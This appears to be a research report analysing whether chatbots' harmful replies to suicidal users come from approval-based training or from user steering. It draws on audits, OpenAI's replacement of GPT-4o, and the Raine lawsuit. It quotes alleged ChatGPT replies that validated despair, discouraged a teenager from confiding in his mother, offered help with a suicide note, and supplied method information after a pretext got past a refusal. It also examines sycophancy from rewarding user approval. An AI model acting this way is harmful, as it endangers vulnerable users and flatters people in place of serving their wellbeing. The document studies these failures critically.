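Replies can also get worse when the user doesn't push. Peart, Hafner and Rocher wrote a 21-turn conversation about everyday tasks in which the user mentions five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, either all in the last message or scattered throughout. Mental health support workers set the standard for how strongly a chatbot should respond in each case, and it was nearly the same for both versions. GPT-5.5 met the standard in 59 percent of conversations when the signs were all in the last message and 3 percent when they were scattered. Claude Opus 5 fell from 97 to 87 percent.

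This user never argued, refused help or asked for agreement, so the decline seems to come from models failing to connect remarks made several turns apart, or giving those remarks less weight when the user has asked for something else. The study measured missed distress, not validation of despair, but it shows that a decline over many turns is not by itself evidence that a model is sycophantic or that the user is steering it.

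Researchers could separate the effect of user pressure from that of a trained habit by testing two copies of a model, only one of them trained on user approval, with and without pressure from the user. If, for example, pressure raised harmful replies from 2 to 5 percent in the ordinary copy and from 2 to 20 percent in the approval-trained copy, the second increase would be 15 points larger, and approval training would account for that difference. None of these evaluations made this comparison.

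### From a difference in design to its cause

The audit and the companion-app test both give strong evidence that a chatbot's design affects how it responds to a suicidal user. The audit used no system prompt and no memory of earlier conversations, so neither can explain the differences it found between chatbots. But the chatbots still differed in their training, including any rewards for user approval, and in their default reasoning settings, and either could matter.

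The companion-app results have more possible explanations, because the public products also have their own instructions and filters. The FIGS experiment shows how much instructions alone can change a model's behavior. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from their data whether the failures came from prompts, training, product design or something else. Yet they write in their appendix that companion apps combine empathy with harmful help because both serve engagement. That is plausible for a product built to keep people talking, but the test did not measure what any company rewarded.

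The rankings do not closely match what companies have disclosed about training on approval. OpenAI has acknowledged using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward, but GPT-5.5 had few red flags, and OpenAI's newer models recommended help more persistently than Claude. Claude models stopped referring the user to help soonest, although the Anthropic reward model that Sharma and colleagues tested was roughly neutral toward disempowering replies. Companies do not publish the full rewards behind their current models, so these comparisons are only weak evidence against the engagement explanation.

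Peart and colleagues suggest that written rules could explain some of the differences. In their guidelines, Anthropic asks Claude to protect users' interests even when users have not raised them, while OpenAI tells its models never to override what a user or developer has asked for. The team proposes testing one model separately under two system prompts, one with instructions to attend to the user's wellbeing and the other with instructions to help only with the request. This would test the effect of instructions without changing the model's training.

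Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, ran 810 conversations between nine chatbots and 30 kinds of vulnerable simulated user. How concerning the replies were depended on both the chatbot and the user's condition and aims. Psychologically healthy simulated users with the same aims received less concerning replies. Newer models were generally safer, except for Grok. This seems to conflict with the other audit's finding on newer versions, but the two studies tested different models, and a chatbot can become less likely to validate harmful beliefs while also stopping its referrals sooner.

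### How realistic the simulated users are

The user in the audit had no age, history or circumstances and refused help ten times from a fixed script. Real people rarely do that. They explain themselves, change their minds or agree to call a sister the next day. If a chatbot asked what made calling a crisis line difficult, the next scripted line ignored the question. The audit could therefore measure how often chatbots asked such questions, but not whether the questions would have persuaded anyone to seek help.

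The opening was also artificial, because a user who states suicidal thoughts in the first sentence gives the chatbot an unusually clear signal. The experiment with scattered signs suggests that many chatbots would do worse if the distress emerged gradually. So the audit may overstate how reliably chatbots recommend help in ordinary use, even though its user was unusually stubborn.

Simulated users who respond to the chatbot solve some of these problems. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) used ten clinician-written profiles that varied in suicide risk and in how openly the user disclosed it. In the study by Weilnhammer and colleagues, 27 clinicians rated the realism of simulated exchanges an average of 4.15 out of 5. But the model playing the user had instructions to provoke unsafe replies, so the study could not measure how often such replies occur in real use. A responsive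 user's messages also vary from one conversation to the next, which makes it harder to isolate the chatbot's contribution.

Both kinds of test are short compared with the weeks of conversation that preceded some reported deaths. Even many "multi-turn" tests barely go beyond the first reply. Of the 419 multi-turn tasks in *DistressBench*, 416 have exactly three user messages, so a chatbot that would give in at the fourth message could pass all 416.

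Fixed scripts also become less useful once developers train on them, as *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* points out. Nepal and colleagues published their full script, so other researchers can repeat the audit, but a company could also train a model to handle those ten refusals. The model might then do well on the same test and still give way to a person who refuses help in different words.

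## What changed when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and, as Platformer reported, immediately cut off access to GPT-4o. Hundreds of millions of people with much the same worries as the week before were now talking to a differently trained chatbot. This makes the switch a rough natural experiment, which allows a before-and-after comparison even though nobody designed it as research. ChatGPT's replies to people in crisis improved, according to OpenAI's measurements and outside psychiatrists, whereas they should have stayed about the same if users' own framing determined them.

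### GPT-5 and an admission about long conversations

OpenAI first compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o on August 26, in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). It said GPT-5 had reduced "non-ideal" responses in mental health emergencies by more than 25 percent, and was also less sycophantic and less likely to encourage unhealthy emotional reliance. The company had trained GPT-5 with a new safety method called safe completions, which teaches a model to be as helpful as it can within safety limits, for instance by giving a partial answer.

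In the same post, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training "may degrade" as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, then give an answer that breaks OpenAI's rules many messages later. The filters meant to block unsafe replies had also let some through, usually because they rated the content as less serious than it was.

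This kind of degradation can happen even if a model isn't rewarded for user approval. But by itself it doesn't explain why a model would agree that life is hopeless rather than just stop mentioning hotlines.

### The October update

On October 3 OpenAI updated GPT-5 with the help of more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors, who wrote ideal replies to difficult messages and rated the replies of different models. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports the results and OpenAI's estimates of how many users show signs of trouble.

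| | Suicide and self-harm | Psychosis or mania | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users showing signs in a given week | 0.15% | 0.07% | 0.15% |
| Messages showing signs | 0.05% | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| Reduction in undesired replies from GPT-4o to the October GPT-5, rated by clinicians | 52% | 39% | 42% |
| Automated test score, August GPT-5 | 77% | 27% | 50% |
| Automated test score, October GPT-5 | 91% | 92% | 97% |

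The 0.15 percent for suicide covers only explicit signs of possible planning or intent. The share of messages also includes ideation and implicit signs. Someone who writes only that nothing will ever get better could therefore be missing from the first row. Some users also appear in more than one column.

OpenAI warns that such rare events are hard to count. If 150 of every 100,000 users were at risk, a hypothetical detector that caught 90 percent of them and wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of everyone else would flag 135 people correctly and about 100 by mistake. OpenAI has published no matching estimate from the months when GPT-4o was the default, so the natural experiment can show how the chatbot's replies changed but not whether fewer people became suicidal or dependent after the switch.

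### What the scores compare

Only the clinicians' ratings include GPT-4o. The clinicians rated more than 1,800 replies to deliberately difficult conversations, 630 of them about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI reported the percentage reductions in replies the clinicians disliked, but not how often they disliked each model's replies. A 52 percent reduction would leave about 19 disliked replies per 100 if clinicians had disliked 40 of every 100 GPT-4o replies about suicide, and about 5 if they had disliked 10.

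The clinicians agreed with one another on 71 to 77 percent of replies. This is only fair agreement, since two people choosing at random between "desirable" and "undesirable" would agree half the time, but disagreement alone probably wouldn't favor the newer model in all three areas. More seriously, OpenAI did not say what was wrong with the undesirable replies, so one that left out a hotline may have counted the same as one that endorsed the user's hopelessness.

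The automated scores compare the August and October versions of GPT-5. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), language models checked each reply for anything the company's policies prohibit, and OpenAI built the tests around cases that existing models handled badly. Testing on such cases helps find faults but can exaggerate progress. If two equally good models each fail on 20 percent of prompts, with no overlap, a test made only of the first model's failures would give it 0 percent and the second 100 percent.

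The scores also vary between runs. In the addendum, GPT-5's score on prompts about the intention to self-harm rose from 0.874 for the August version to 0.933 for the October version. When OpenAI scored both versions again for the system card of their successor, GPT-5.1, each got 0.893. The second scoring still showed an improvement on requests for self-harm instructions, from 0.858 to 0.943, and very large improvements on psychosis and emotional reliance.

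OpenAI had described the August version of GPT-5 as less sycophantic than GPT-4o, yet it passed only about a quarter of the psychosis and mania test. Making the model less agreeable in general evidently did not teach it to handle people in distress. Within two months, training aimed at that problem raised the score above 90 percent. OpenAI did not say whether it also changed its use of user feedback between the two versions, so it is likely but not certain that the clinicians' work contributed to the higher score.

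### Outside tests, and long conversations again

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Common Sense Media, an advocacy group for children, and a team of psychiatrists at Stanford compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o in October. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, said GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and tailored its advice to the person's symptoms instead of giving a generic reply that only suggested a crisis line. But she said it could not detect harmful patterns over a longer conversation. The MIT lab that had worked with OpenAI on its earlier trial also found the new model much better in simulated crises, but still weak when users described feeling addicted to a chatbot.

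Common Sense Media's public ratings were harsher. Robbie Torney, who runs its AI programs, said in a statement that ChatGPT had made meaningful progress but "becomes less safe during extended conversations". In November, the organization's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) rated the risk to teenagers from using chatbots for mental health support as "unacceptable", although the chatbots had improved at handling explicit talk of suicide.

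OpenAI, by contrast, estimated that its latest models were more than 95 percent reliable in long conversations that it had chosen because they were likely to go wrong. Both assessments may be right. OpenAI's charted results for long conversations came from users asking for instructions for self-harm or suicide, and a model can refuse every such request without detecting that someone has grown steadily more hopeless over an evening. The 95 percent figure is a good result for such hard cases if it means the share of conversations without a failure. But if it means the share of individual replies without one, and failures are independent, a conversation with 20 risky moments would have a 64 percent chance of at least one failure.

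Before releasing GPT-5.3 Instant in 2026, OpenAI introduced tests in which simulated users hold extended conversations about self-harm and emotional reliance. In May 2026 it described "safety summaries", meant to help ChatGPT recognize a risk that becomes clear only over time. In internal tests of everyday chats, OpenAI found no meaningful user preference between replies written with and without the summaries. The summaries apparently don't reduce user approval, but a company choosing between versions by approval alone would have had no reason to keep them.

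### How OpenAI had trained GPT-4o

Sam Schechner and colleagues at The Wall Street Journal reported some of what OpenAI left unexplained about the versions of GPT-4o that people used before and after the April 2025 rollback. Low (2025) reproduces their article in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*.

People who worked on GPT-4o told the Journal that ChatGPT showed users pairs of replies millions of times a day and asked which they preferred. OpenAI then trained the model on their choices, a method the company called LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". Early versions that relied heavily on LUPO did not do appreciably better on internal tests of science or reasoning, but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models. One person said the method had given ChatGPT's daily user numbers a "wow" bump.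 Engineers kept using the method for later updates, although some staff had warned that too much of it could make the model unsafe.

If this is accurate, users' approval was part of GPT-4o's training from the start, and the thumbs-up signal OpenAI disclosed in April 2025 added to it. That would help explain why Altman complained about more than one update, and why the version OpenAI restored was still sycophantic. "Engagement-optimized" here means that OpenAI rewarded the replies people chose, and people used the model more often as a result. The sources don't describe any reward for return visits.

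The Journal's sources do not say how LUPO affected conversations about suicide, and a reply can win a side-by-side comparison by being clearer or funnier. But their accounts are the best public evidence that approval strongly influenced the model people were using in the spring and summer of 2025.

### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

Many users told OpenAI that GPT-5 was cold and that they had lost a friend, and the company quickly restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Roytburg (2025) reports in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch* that Altman conceded that the company had handled the launch badly.

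This return weakens the natural experiment. The people who went back to GPT-4o were those who most wanted its style, and they probably included some of the users most inclined to seek validation. Comparing GPT-5 and GPT-4o users' conversations after August would therefore mix the model's effect with differences between the users. The clinicians' ratings avoid this problem if both models answered the same conversations, which OpenAI implies but does not state.

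OpenAI also began to change models in the middle of a chat. It had announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would soon send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, a slower kind that works through a problem before answering, whichever model the user had picked. GPT-4o users noticed and objected. In a statement that Willison (2025) quoted in late September, Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained that the switch applied to single messages and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. From then on, GPT-5 might have answered the most sensitive messages from users who had chosen GPT-4o.

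In mid-October Altman wrote that OpenAI had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and that ChatGPT could be friendlier again. Users could now choose a personality such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Turley declared a "Code Orange" that month in a message to all staff. He wrote that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

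In the spring, OpenAI had declared a "code orange" over sycophancy, according to Schechner and colleagues. In early December it declared a "code red", in which Altman told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals" and gave the top spot on LM Arena as an example of what he wanted. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI balances user feedback against expert review and extensive testing, so that ChatGPT can be warmer without becoming overly agreeable. The company also said it had adjusted its training to keep feedback from having too much influence.

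OpenAI could meet a target for daily users with faster replies or better image generation, and the target is not itself a reward signal. The memo about user signals is more directly relevant because it concerns training. The two documents show that the pressure that had favored GPT-4o's training method remained after OpenAI knew the method's risks, but they don't show that the company accepted worse replies to suicidal people in return for growth.

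### Safety scores after the memo

OpenAI says that feedback from people who missed GPT-4o shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. GPT-5.1 Instant, the standard chat version, scored a little lower than the October GPT-5 on psychosis and mania (0.883, down from 0.944) and on emotional reliance (0.945, down from 0.986), but slightly higher on self-harm. A friendlier manner may have lowered those two scores, as Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments on warm models would suggest, but most of the October improvement remained.

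When OpenAI tested several model generations together on difficult self-harm prompts, GPT-5.1 Instant scored 0.836, GPT-5.2 Instant 0.936, GPT-5.3 Instant 0.884 and GPT-5.5 Instant 0.878. The failure rate nearly doubled between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3, from 6.4 to 11.6 percent. OpenAI acknowledged the decline before releasing GPT-5.3 but reported that online experiments had shown no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm.

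The tests don't establish that training on user signals caused the drop. The drop came after Altman's memo, but GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released before the memo, scored lower than any of these models, and the company has not disclosed how much weight user feedback had in each model. The tests also leave out ChatGPT's filters and other safeguards outside the model, so the replies people received may have been safer than the scores suggest.

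### GPT-4o's retirement

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It explained that newer models now had warmth and enthusiasm settings and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Fortune (2026) calculated that this was about 100,000 people, based on an estimated 100 million daily users.

That small share is a poor measure of how many people preferred GPT-4o. *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima, reports that only people paying at least $20 a month could use the model, and that they had to select it from a submenu for every new chat. If one user in 20 paid that much, 0.1 percent of all users would be 2 percent of those with access.

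People briefed on the decision gave the Journal another reason. OpenAI officials had said in internal meetings that they found GPT-4o's potential for harm hard to contain and wanted to move people to safer models. Altman had said publicly in October that the model was harming some users, but he promised that paying adults could keep it for the time being. OpenAI kept offering it for several months because other users loved it.

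Some users said GPT-4o had saved them. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the Journal that it had talked him out of a suicide attempt one night in April 2025 and later encouraged him to repair his relationship with his parents. If his account is right, the model did the opposite of what its critics describe, in the same month that OpenAI withdrew an update because it flattered users. Anina Lampret, a former family therapist, feared that removing the model could lead to suicides. Her worry is reasonable for people who had come to depend on it, but OpenAI has published nothing on how its former users fared.

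OpenAI continued to train on users' reactions after it retired GPT-4o. According to its policy *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, OpenAI improves ChatGPT by training it further on people's conversations unless they opt out. Under the policy, people who opt out can still click thumbs up or thumbs down, and this feedback covers the entire conversation. The policy doesn't specify whether these clicks serve as a reward, as they did in April 2025, or how much they count. In August 2025, OpenAI said only that it had "changed how we use feedback" and was trying to measure long-term usefulness.

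### Why the replacement does not isolate the reward

The clinicians' ratings and the Stanford comparison are strong evidence that how a chatbot treats users doesn't depend only on the users. The replies changed when the model changed, and OpenAI's own work improved them. The differences between companies' chatbots in scripted tests gave reason to expect this.

Between the spring and October of 2025, OpenAI changed how it used feedback, replaced GPT-4o, adopted safe completions, trained on clinicians' examples, added reminders to take breaks and began routing distressed users to other models. It estimates that bad replies about suicide and self-harm fell by 65 percent in actual use, but that figure combines the effects of the improved model and the additional safeguards, so it is hard to tell which changes mattered.

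Routing alone could have greatly reduced failures. In the GPT-5.1 system card, the August version of GPT-5 Instant failed 14.2 percent of the prompts asking for self-harm instructions, and the reasoning version failed 2.1 percent. If OpenAI had sent every such conversation to the reasoning model, failures on this test would have fallen by 85 percent without retraining or any change to the reward for user approval.

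Outsiders can't separate the possible causes by comparing GPT-4o with GPT-5, because the models differ in too many ways. OpenAI did keep GPT-4o available to developers after removing it from ChatGPT, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. The early versions of GPT-4o that the Journal describes would be far more useful, since some relied heavily on users' choices and OpenAI had already compared their science and reasoning scores. If OpenAI still has those versions and otherwise similar ones that relied less on users' choices, it could give both the same conversations with a suicidal user and count how often each agrees that nothing will improve.

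## Raine v. OpenAI and the claim that the user steered the chatbot

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after about seven months of regular conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Altman that August, alleging that the company had designed GPT-4o to make people like their son dependent on it. No court has yet tested their allegations. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death and argues that his misuse of it contributed to the harm. The suit is therefore a direct dispute between the engagement explanation and the user-steering explanation. But it concerns one user and one chatbot, so it doesn't provide the comparison that researchers get by sending the same script to many chatbots.

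### The parents' account of the conversations

The allegations appear in the *Complaint* (2025), which the family's lawyers, Edelson PC, filed on August 26, and in their *First Amended Complaint*, which followed that autumn. Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024 for geometry, chemistry and Spanish. By late autumn he was telling it that he felt lonely and saw life as meaningless. In December he wrote that he found it calming to know that suicide was possible. ChatGPT replied that there was no shame in feeling this way and that many anxious people find solace in imagining an "escape hatch".

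That reply is hard to classify. Telling someone they are not alone in having such thoughts can be good support, but the part the lawyers quote contains no referral and presents the idea of suicide as a way to regain control.

If the quotations are accurate, several later replies are much clearer. In March 2025 Adam told ChatGPT that he had attempted suicide, and that his mother had said nothing when he tried to get her to notice an injury. ChatGPT called this "aching proof" that the one person who should be paying attention could not see his pain, and added that he was not invisible to it. On March 27, after he described a difficult talk with his mother, ChatGPT said it was "honestly wise" to avoid opening up to her about this kind of pain. Minutes later he wrote that he wanted to leave something in his room so that someone would find it and try to stop him. ChatGPT asked him not to, and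 suggested making their conversation "the first place where someone actually sees you".

The parents also allege that in April ChatGPT told Adam he did not owe them his survival, offered to help him write a suicide note, and said it would not call his wish to die irrational. These replies would count as validation of despair. The March 27 replies did harm differently, by discouraging him from telling people who could have helped. The parents also allege that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods, a separate failure that could have a separate cause.

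According to the amended complaint, Adam's use rose from under an hour a day in December to nearly four hours in March. OpenAI's monitoring software flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, but the company never stopped a conversation.

### Agreeableness, memory and rewritten rules

The parents blame several features of GPT-4o. They say it flattered and validated users even in a crisis, used human-sounding expressions of empathy, and ended replies with offers to keep talking. They also blame its memory, which OpenAI had turned on by default and which they say built a psychiatric profile of their son. They infer the purpose of these features mostly from the replies, but a model could offer to keep listening because it was trained to prolong conversations or because it was trained to be kind. Schechner and colleagues' reporting on how OpenAI trained GPT-4o on the replies users preferred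 is better evidence of what the company rewarded, though it covers users' approval of replies rather than the length of their conversations.

The amended complaint's main addition concerns OpenAI's written rules. Under guidelines from 2022, ChatGPT was supposed to decline requests for content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm. On May 8, 2024, five days before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced them with the Model Spec. In conversations about mental health, the model was now supposed to let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support, provide crisis resources, and not "change or quit the conversation". The parents say a revision on February 12, 2025, took suicide and self-harm off the list of disallowed content and moved them to a section on taking extra care in risky situations.

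The parents argue that OpenAI gave up a firm refusal to keep people engaged. They seem to read the old rule too broadly. A teenager who writes that life is meaningless is not asking for content that promotes self-harm, so the 2022 wording would not obviously have stopped ChatGPT from discussing his feelings. That wording better supports their argument about his questions on suicide methods.

The newer rules explain only some of the alleged replies. An instruction never to quit the conversation could explain why ChatGPT kept talking after Adam disclosed his attempts. But under the February version, the model was also supposed to avoid encouraging self-harm or normalizing harmful behavior, and to guide people toward further help. If ChatGPT advised Adam against confiding in his mother, it broke these rules. Other rewards in training can give a model habits that the rules forbid, so training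 is a more plausible source of that advice than the rules.

The parents point out that Adam's use rose steeply after the February revision, from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April. However, a teenager whose condition was getting worse might have written more whatever the rules were. A published document also doesn't change how a chatbot behaves until the company trains or instructs a model to follow it.

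The parents also argue that OpenAI tested GPT-4o too narrowly. They cite OpenAI figures showing that the model scored 100 percent on single prompts about self-harm instructions but 73.5 percent in a later test that used multi-turn conversations. The second test may also have used harder prompts, but the drop is consistent with OpenAI's admission that its safeguards can degrade in long conversations. The parents call that explanation a distraction because, they say, ChatGPT often gave Adam no warning even in a first exchange. If the complete logs confirm this, degradation in long conversations can't be the whole cause.

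### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI responded on November 25, 2025. According to Claims Journal, the company called the death a tragedy but said that a "full reading" of Adam's chat history showed that ChatGPT had not caused it. It said he had told the chatbot that for several years before using it, he had significant risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts. The family's complaint supports this, since it quotes him as writing that he had been suicidal since he was about 11.

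OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. In his last weeks and days, he told ChatGPT that he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted and that they had ignored his cries for help. On this account, Adam was already seriously ill, and people who could have acted in person did not respond.

OpenAI's other main argument is about how Raine used ChatGPT. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine's ChatGPT Rule Violations as Potential Cause* quotes the filing, which lists "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" among the possible causes of the harm. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that OpenAI cited terms of use that prohibit asking ChatGPT for advice about self-harm. The terms also warn users not to rely on ChatGPT's output as their only source of truth.

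A user who gives a false purpose to get an answer that ChatGPT has just withheld seems to fit this description, and according to the amended complaint, Adam did this. The argument has some force because students, nurses and novelists have good reasons to ask about suicide, and a chatbot can't check who is asking. If it refused everyone, it would fail many people to stop a few, and some of those few would look elsewhere.

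Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the filing "disturbing". He said OpenAI was trying to find fault with everyone else, and was even accusing Adam of breaking its terms by using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

That reply is a good answer to the argument about the terms of use. Breaking the terms may affect how much OpenAI owes the family, but it doesn't explain why the model replied as it did. OpenAI would also find it hard to call conversations about suicide unforeseeable, because it had published rules for how the model should conduct them. But those rules also required the model to encourage people to seek help, so "programmed to act" claims more than the evidence supports. The family would need to show that OpenAI's training rewarded something different from what its rules required.

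### A hundred referrals and one piece of bad advice

ChatGPT could have referred Adam to help as often as OpenAI says and still have discouraged him from seeking it, as his family alleges. The family acknowledges in the amended complaint that ChatGPT sometimes added crisis resources to its answers and gently suggested reaching out when Adam said he was about to act. A chatbot could tell someone to seek help a hundred times and still do serious harm if, on the day he was considering confiding in his mother, it advised him not to.

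On March 27, ChatGPT reportedly offered to help Adam think through who might be safest to talk to, "or we can keep it just here, just us." This would certainly count as an attempt to isolate him, though the same message might also count as a referral to trusted people.

The count of 100 also combines referrals to crisis resources with referrals to trusted individuals. Varadarajan and colleagues found an association between suggestions to confide in someone close and users reaching out, but found none for suggestions of professional help. It would therefore matter whether ChatGPT mostly gave Adam a hotline number or mostly urged him to talk to his family.

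It is also unclear what to compare the 100 referrals with. By the family's count, Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, so a hundred referrals would be nearly one for every two of Adam's mentions but only about one for every 13 of ChatGPT's. The family's emphasis on ChatGPT mentioning suicide six times as often as Adam did is no better than OpenAI's comparison, because every reply that named a suicide hotline would add to ChatGPT's total. The share of Adam's disclosures that received a referral, broken down by month, would be more useful. If that share fell as the conversations grew longer, it would support the degradation explanation.

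### What a pretext can explain

The complaint dates the pretext to March 2025, when Adam asked ChatGPT about a method and it resisted and gave him crisis resources. He then claimed a harmless purpose, and it answered. His parents allege that ChatGPT had suggested this purpose to him shortly before, while adding that it was also there for him if he was asking for personal reasons. If so, the chatbot was partly responsible for the pretext. They also allege that OpenAI instructed the model to assume good intentions and not to ask users to clarify theirs, which would make almost any pretext more effective, whether or not the company trained the model on user approval.

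Steering is thus a reasonable explanation for some of the information ChatGPT provided, but not for its advice about Adam's mother. In the quoted exchange, he was writing openly about himself. His account of a difficult talk with her may have prompted ChatGPT to take his side, much as the chatbots tested by Cheng and colleagues sided with people describing a quarrel. But his next message said he wanted someone to find out and stop him. If he was steering the conversation then, he was steering it toward help, and ChatGPT's reply directed him away from it.

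That reply also fits poorly with the simplest version of the engagement explanation. A model that tells users what they want to hear should have supported Adam's wish for someone to stop him. The reply fits better with a habit of acting as the user's closest confidant, which could come from training for rapport or return visits, but also from imitating intimate conversations in novels and on forums. On a more charitable reading, ChatGPT was clumsily trying to keep him away from something dangerous. Readers can't rule this out because the lawyers omitted whatever came between its request not to leave the object out and its offer to be the first to see him.

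### Earlier suicidal thoughts and ignored cries for help

Adam's history makes it more likely that he would have been in danger without ChatGPT, but it doesn't show whether the replies increased the danger. Suppose that, of 1,000 teenagers with the same history, 10 would die by suicide within a year without a chatbot and 15 would die with one. All 15 would have had suicidal thoughts before using the chatbot, but 5 of them would have lived without it, so the chance that any given one of the 15 would have lived without it is one in three.

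This assumes that the chatbot never saves anyone. If it prevented three of the original ten deaths and caused eight others, the total would still be 15, but the chance that it caused any given death would rise to eight in 15. These figures are invented, and nobody has real ones. A chatbot that helps some suicidal users could therefore be more likely to have caused a particular death than the overall death rate suggests.

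The argument about ignored cries for help is similarly inconclusive. If nobody around Adam responded, ChatGPT was not the only source of his isolation. But its advice may have mattered more because it was one of the few places where he still got a response.

OpenAI also relies here on what Adam told the chatbot, and the chatbot may have influenced how he saw these events. When his mother said nothing about his injury, she may not have seen it or understood what it was. ChatGPT could have pointed this out and urged him to tell her. According to his parents, it instead treated her silence as confirmation of his worst fears. Some of the rejection he later described may have been real and some an interpretation that ChatGPT had encouraged. Testimony from his family and friends could help distinguish the two.

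### Which versions of GPT-4o he used

Adam died about two weeks before OpenAI released HH, the version of GPT-4o that it later withdrew for sycophancy.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 13, 2024 | OpenAI launches GPT-4o |
| September 2024 | Adam begins using ChatGPT regularly |
| December 2024 | He writes that the possibility of suicide is calming |
| February 12, 2025 | OpenAI revises its rules on self-harm |
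| March 24, 2025 | ChatGPT allegedly treats his mother's silence as proof that she can't see his pain |
| March 27, 2025 | OpenAI releases GG; ChatGPT allegedly advises him not to confide in his mother |
| April 11, 2025 | Adam dies |
| April 24–25, 2025 | OpenAI releases HH |
| April 28, 2025 | OpenAI begins the full rollback |

Adam never used HH, the April update, so it can't explain any of his conversations. The amended complaint misleadingly supports its claim that OpenAI engineered GPT-4o to flatter users by quoting the company's admission that the model "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI wrote this about HH.

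Adam Raine could have used GG, the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored after the rollback, for at most the last 15 days of his life. The March 24 reply came before GG's release, and on March 27 he may have been talking to either GG or its predecessor. Most of the conversations at issue therefore involved versions of GPT-4o from the previous autumn and winter.

This weakens the parents' case but doesn't defeat it. If the thumbs signal was new in the April update, it had no part in Adam's death. But the Journal reported that OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on users' choices between replies since its early versions, so that training could have affected the versions Adam used. The evidence for it comes from unnamed people who worked on the model, whereas OpenAI itself described what went wrong with HH.

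### Selections from the same chat history

The public has seen only small parts of Adam's conversations. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) notes that such cases involve private information that requires sensitivity. That is a fair reason not to publish a dead teenager's messages, but it means outsiders have to rely on what each side's lawyers chose to quote or count.

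The amended complaint shows how much the choice of excerpts can matter. In its opening summary, ChatGPT's last message to Adam seems to end by telling him that his wish to die is human, real and his "to own". A much later passage quotes another part of the same message, in which ChatGPT asks him to talk "before you lean into anything final" and asks what he is feeling at that moment. The summary leaves out this attempt to delay him. Even with it included, the message still validates his despair, and ChatGPT had allegedly just answered a question about his preparations.

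The lawyers quote the harmful replies at length, but in the March exchange they replace ChatGPT's initial resistance with a short note in brackets. They do include some better replies, such as one on March 10 in which ChatGPT told Adam that the part of him that hesitated was worth listening to. OpenAI gives the total number of referrals, but not their wording or what followed them.

Reading the full chat history could settle several of the disputes. Clinicians who didn't know which side had hired them could record whether each ChatGPT reply to Adam's disclosures of suicidal thoughts acknowledged his pain, endorsed hopelessness, urged him to tell someone or discouraged him from doing so. They could also record who first raised each subject. This would show how often ChatGPT gave each kind of reply and whether Adam usually had to push for it.

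Even the complete transcript could not show why the model replied as it did. It records thousands of exchanges, each of which influenced the next, and there is no transcript of Adam talking to a model that was not trained on user approval to compare it with. To investigate the cause, the parents would need OpenAI's training records and the old versions of the model. They could then generate many new replies to the messages he sent on March 27 to help determine whether the original replies were rare accidents or the model's usual response.

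### An adult's case and a more recent death

Adam's age makes it harder to compare him with other users, because teenagers may be easier to influence and ChatGPT's terms treat them differently. Youth would be a weaker explanation for similar allegations about an adult. In a legal alert, the law firm McGuireWoods (2025) summarizes the case of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old whose family sued OpenAI in Los Angeles in November 2025. His family describes him as a successful student from a loving family who began by using ChatGPT for homework. They allege that over months of conversation ChatGPT encouraged him to isolate himself, and that this contributed to his mental illness and suicide.

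This case closely resembles the Raine complaint. Both young men, though different ages, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to confide in it, and it allegedly told them to withdraw from others. Such similar conversations would be unlikely if each user had steered the chatbot there by himself.

But these cases are not a random sample, because lawyers look for clients whose conversations support a claim, and people whom ChatGPT helped have no reason to call them. Shamblin's was one of seven suits that the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed on the same day. Fortune (2025) reported that they concerned six adults and one teenager, four of whom had died by suicide, and that all seven suits accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o despite internal warnings about its sycophancy. If about 1.2 million users a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent, and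 only one in 10,000 of them received such a reply, there would still be 120 new cases every week. Similar complaints are therefore good evidence that the failure recurs, but they don't show how common it is.

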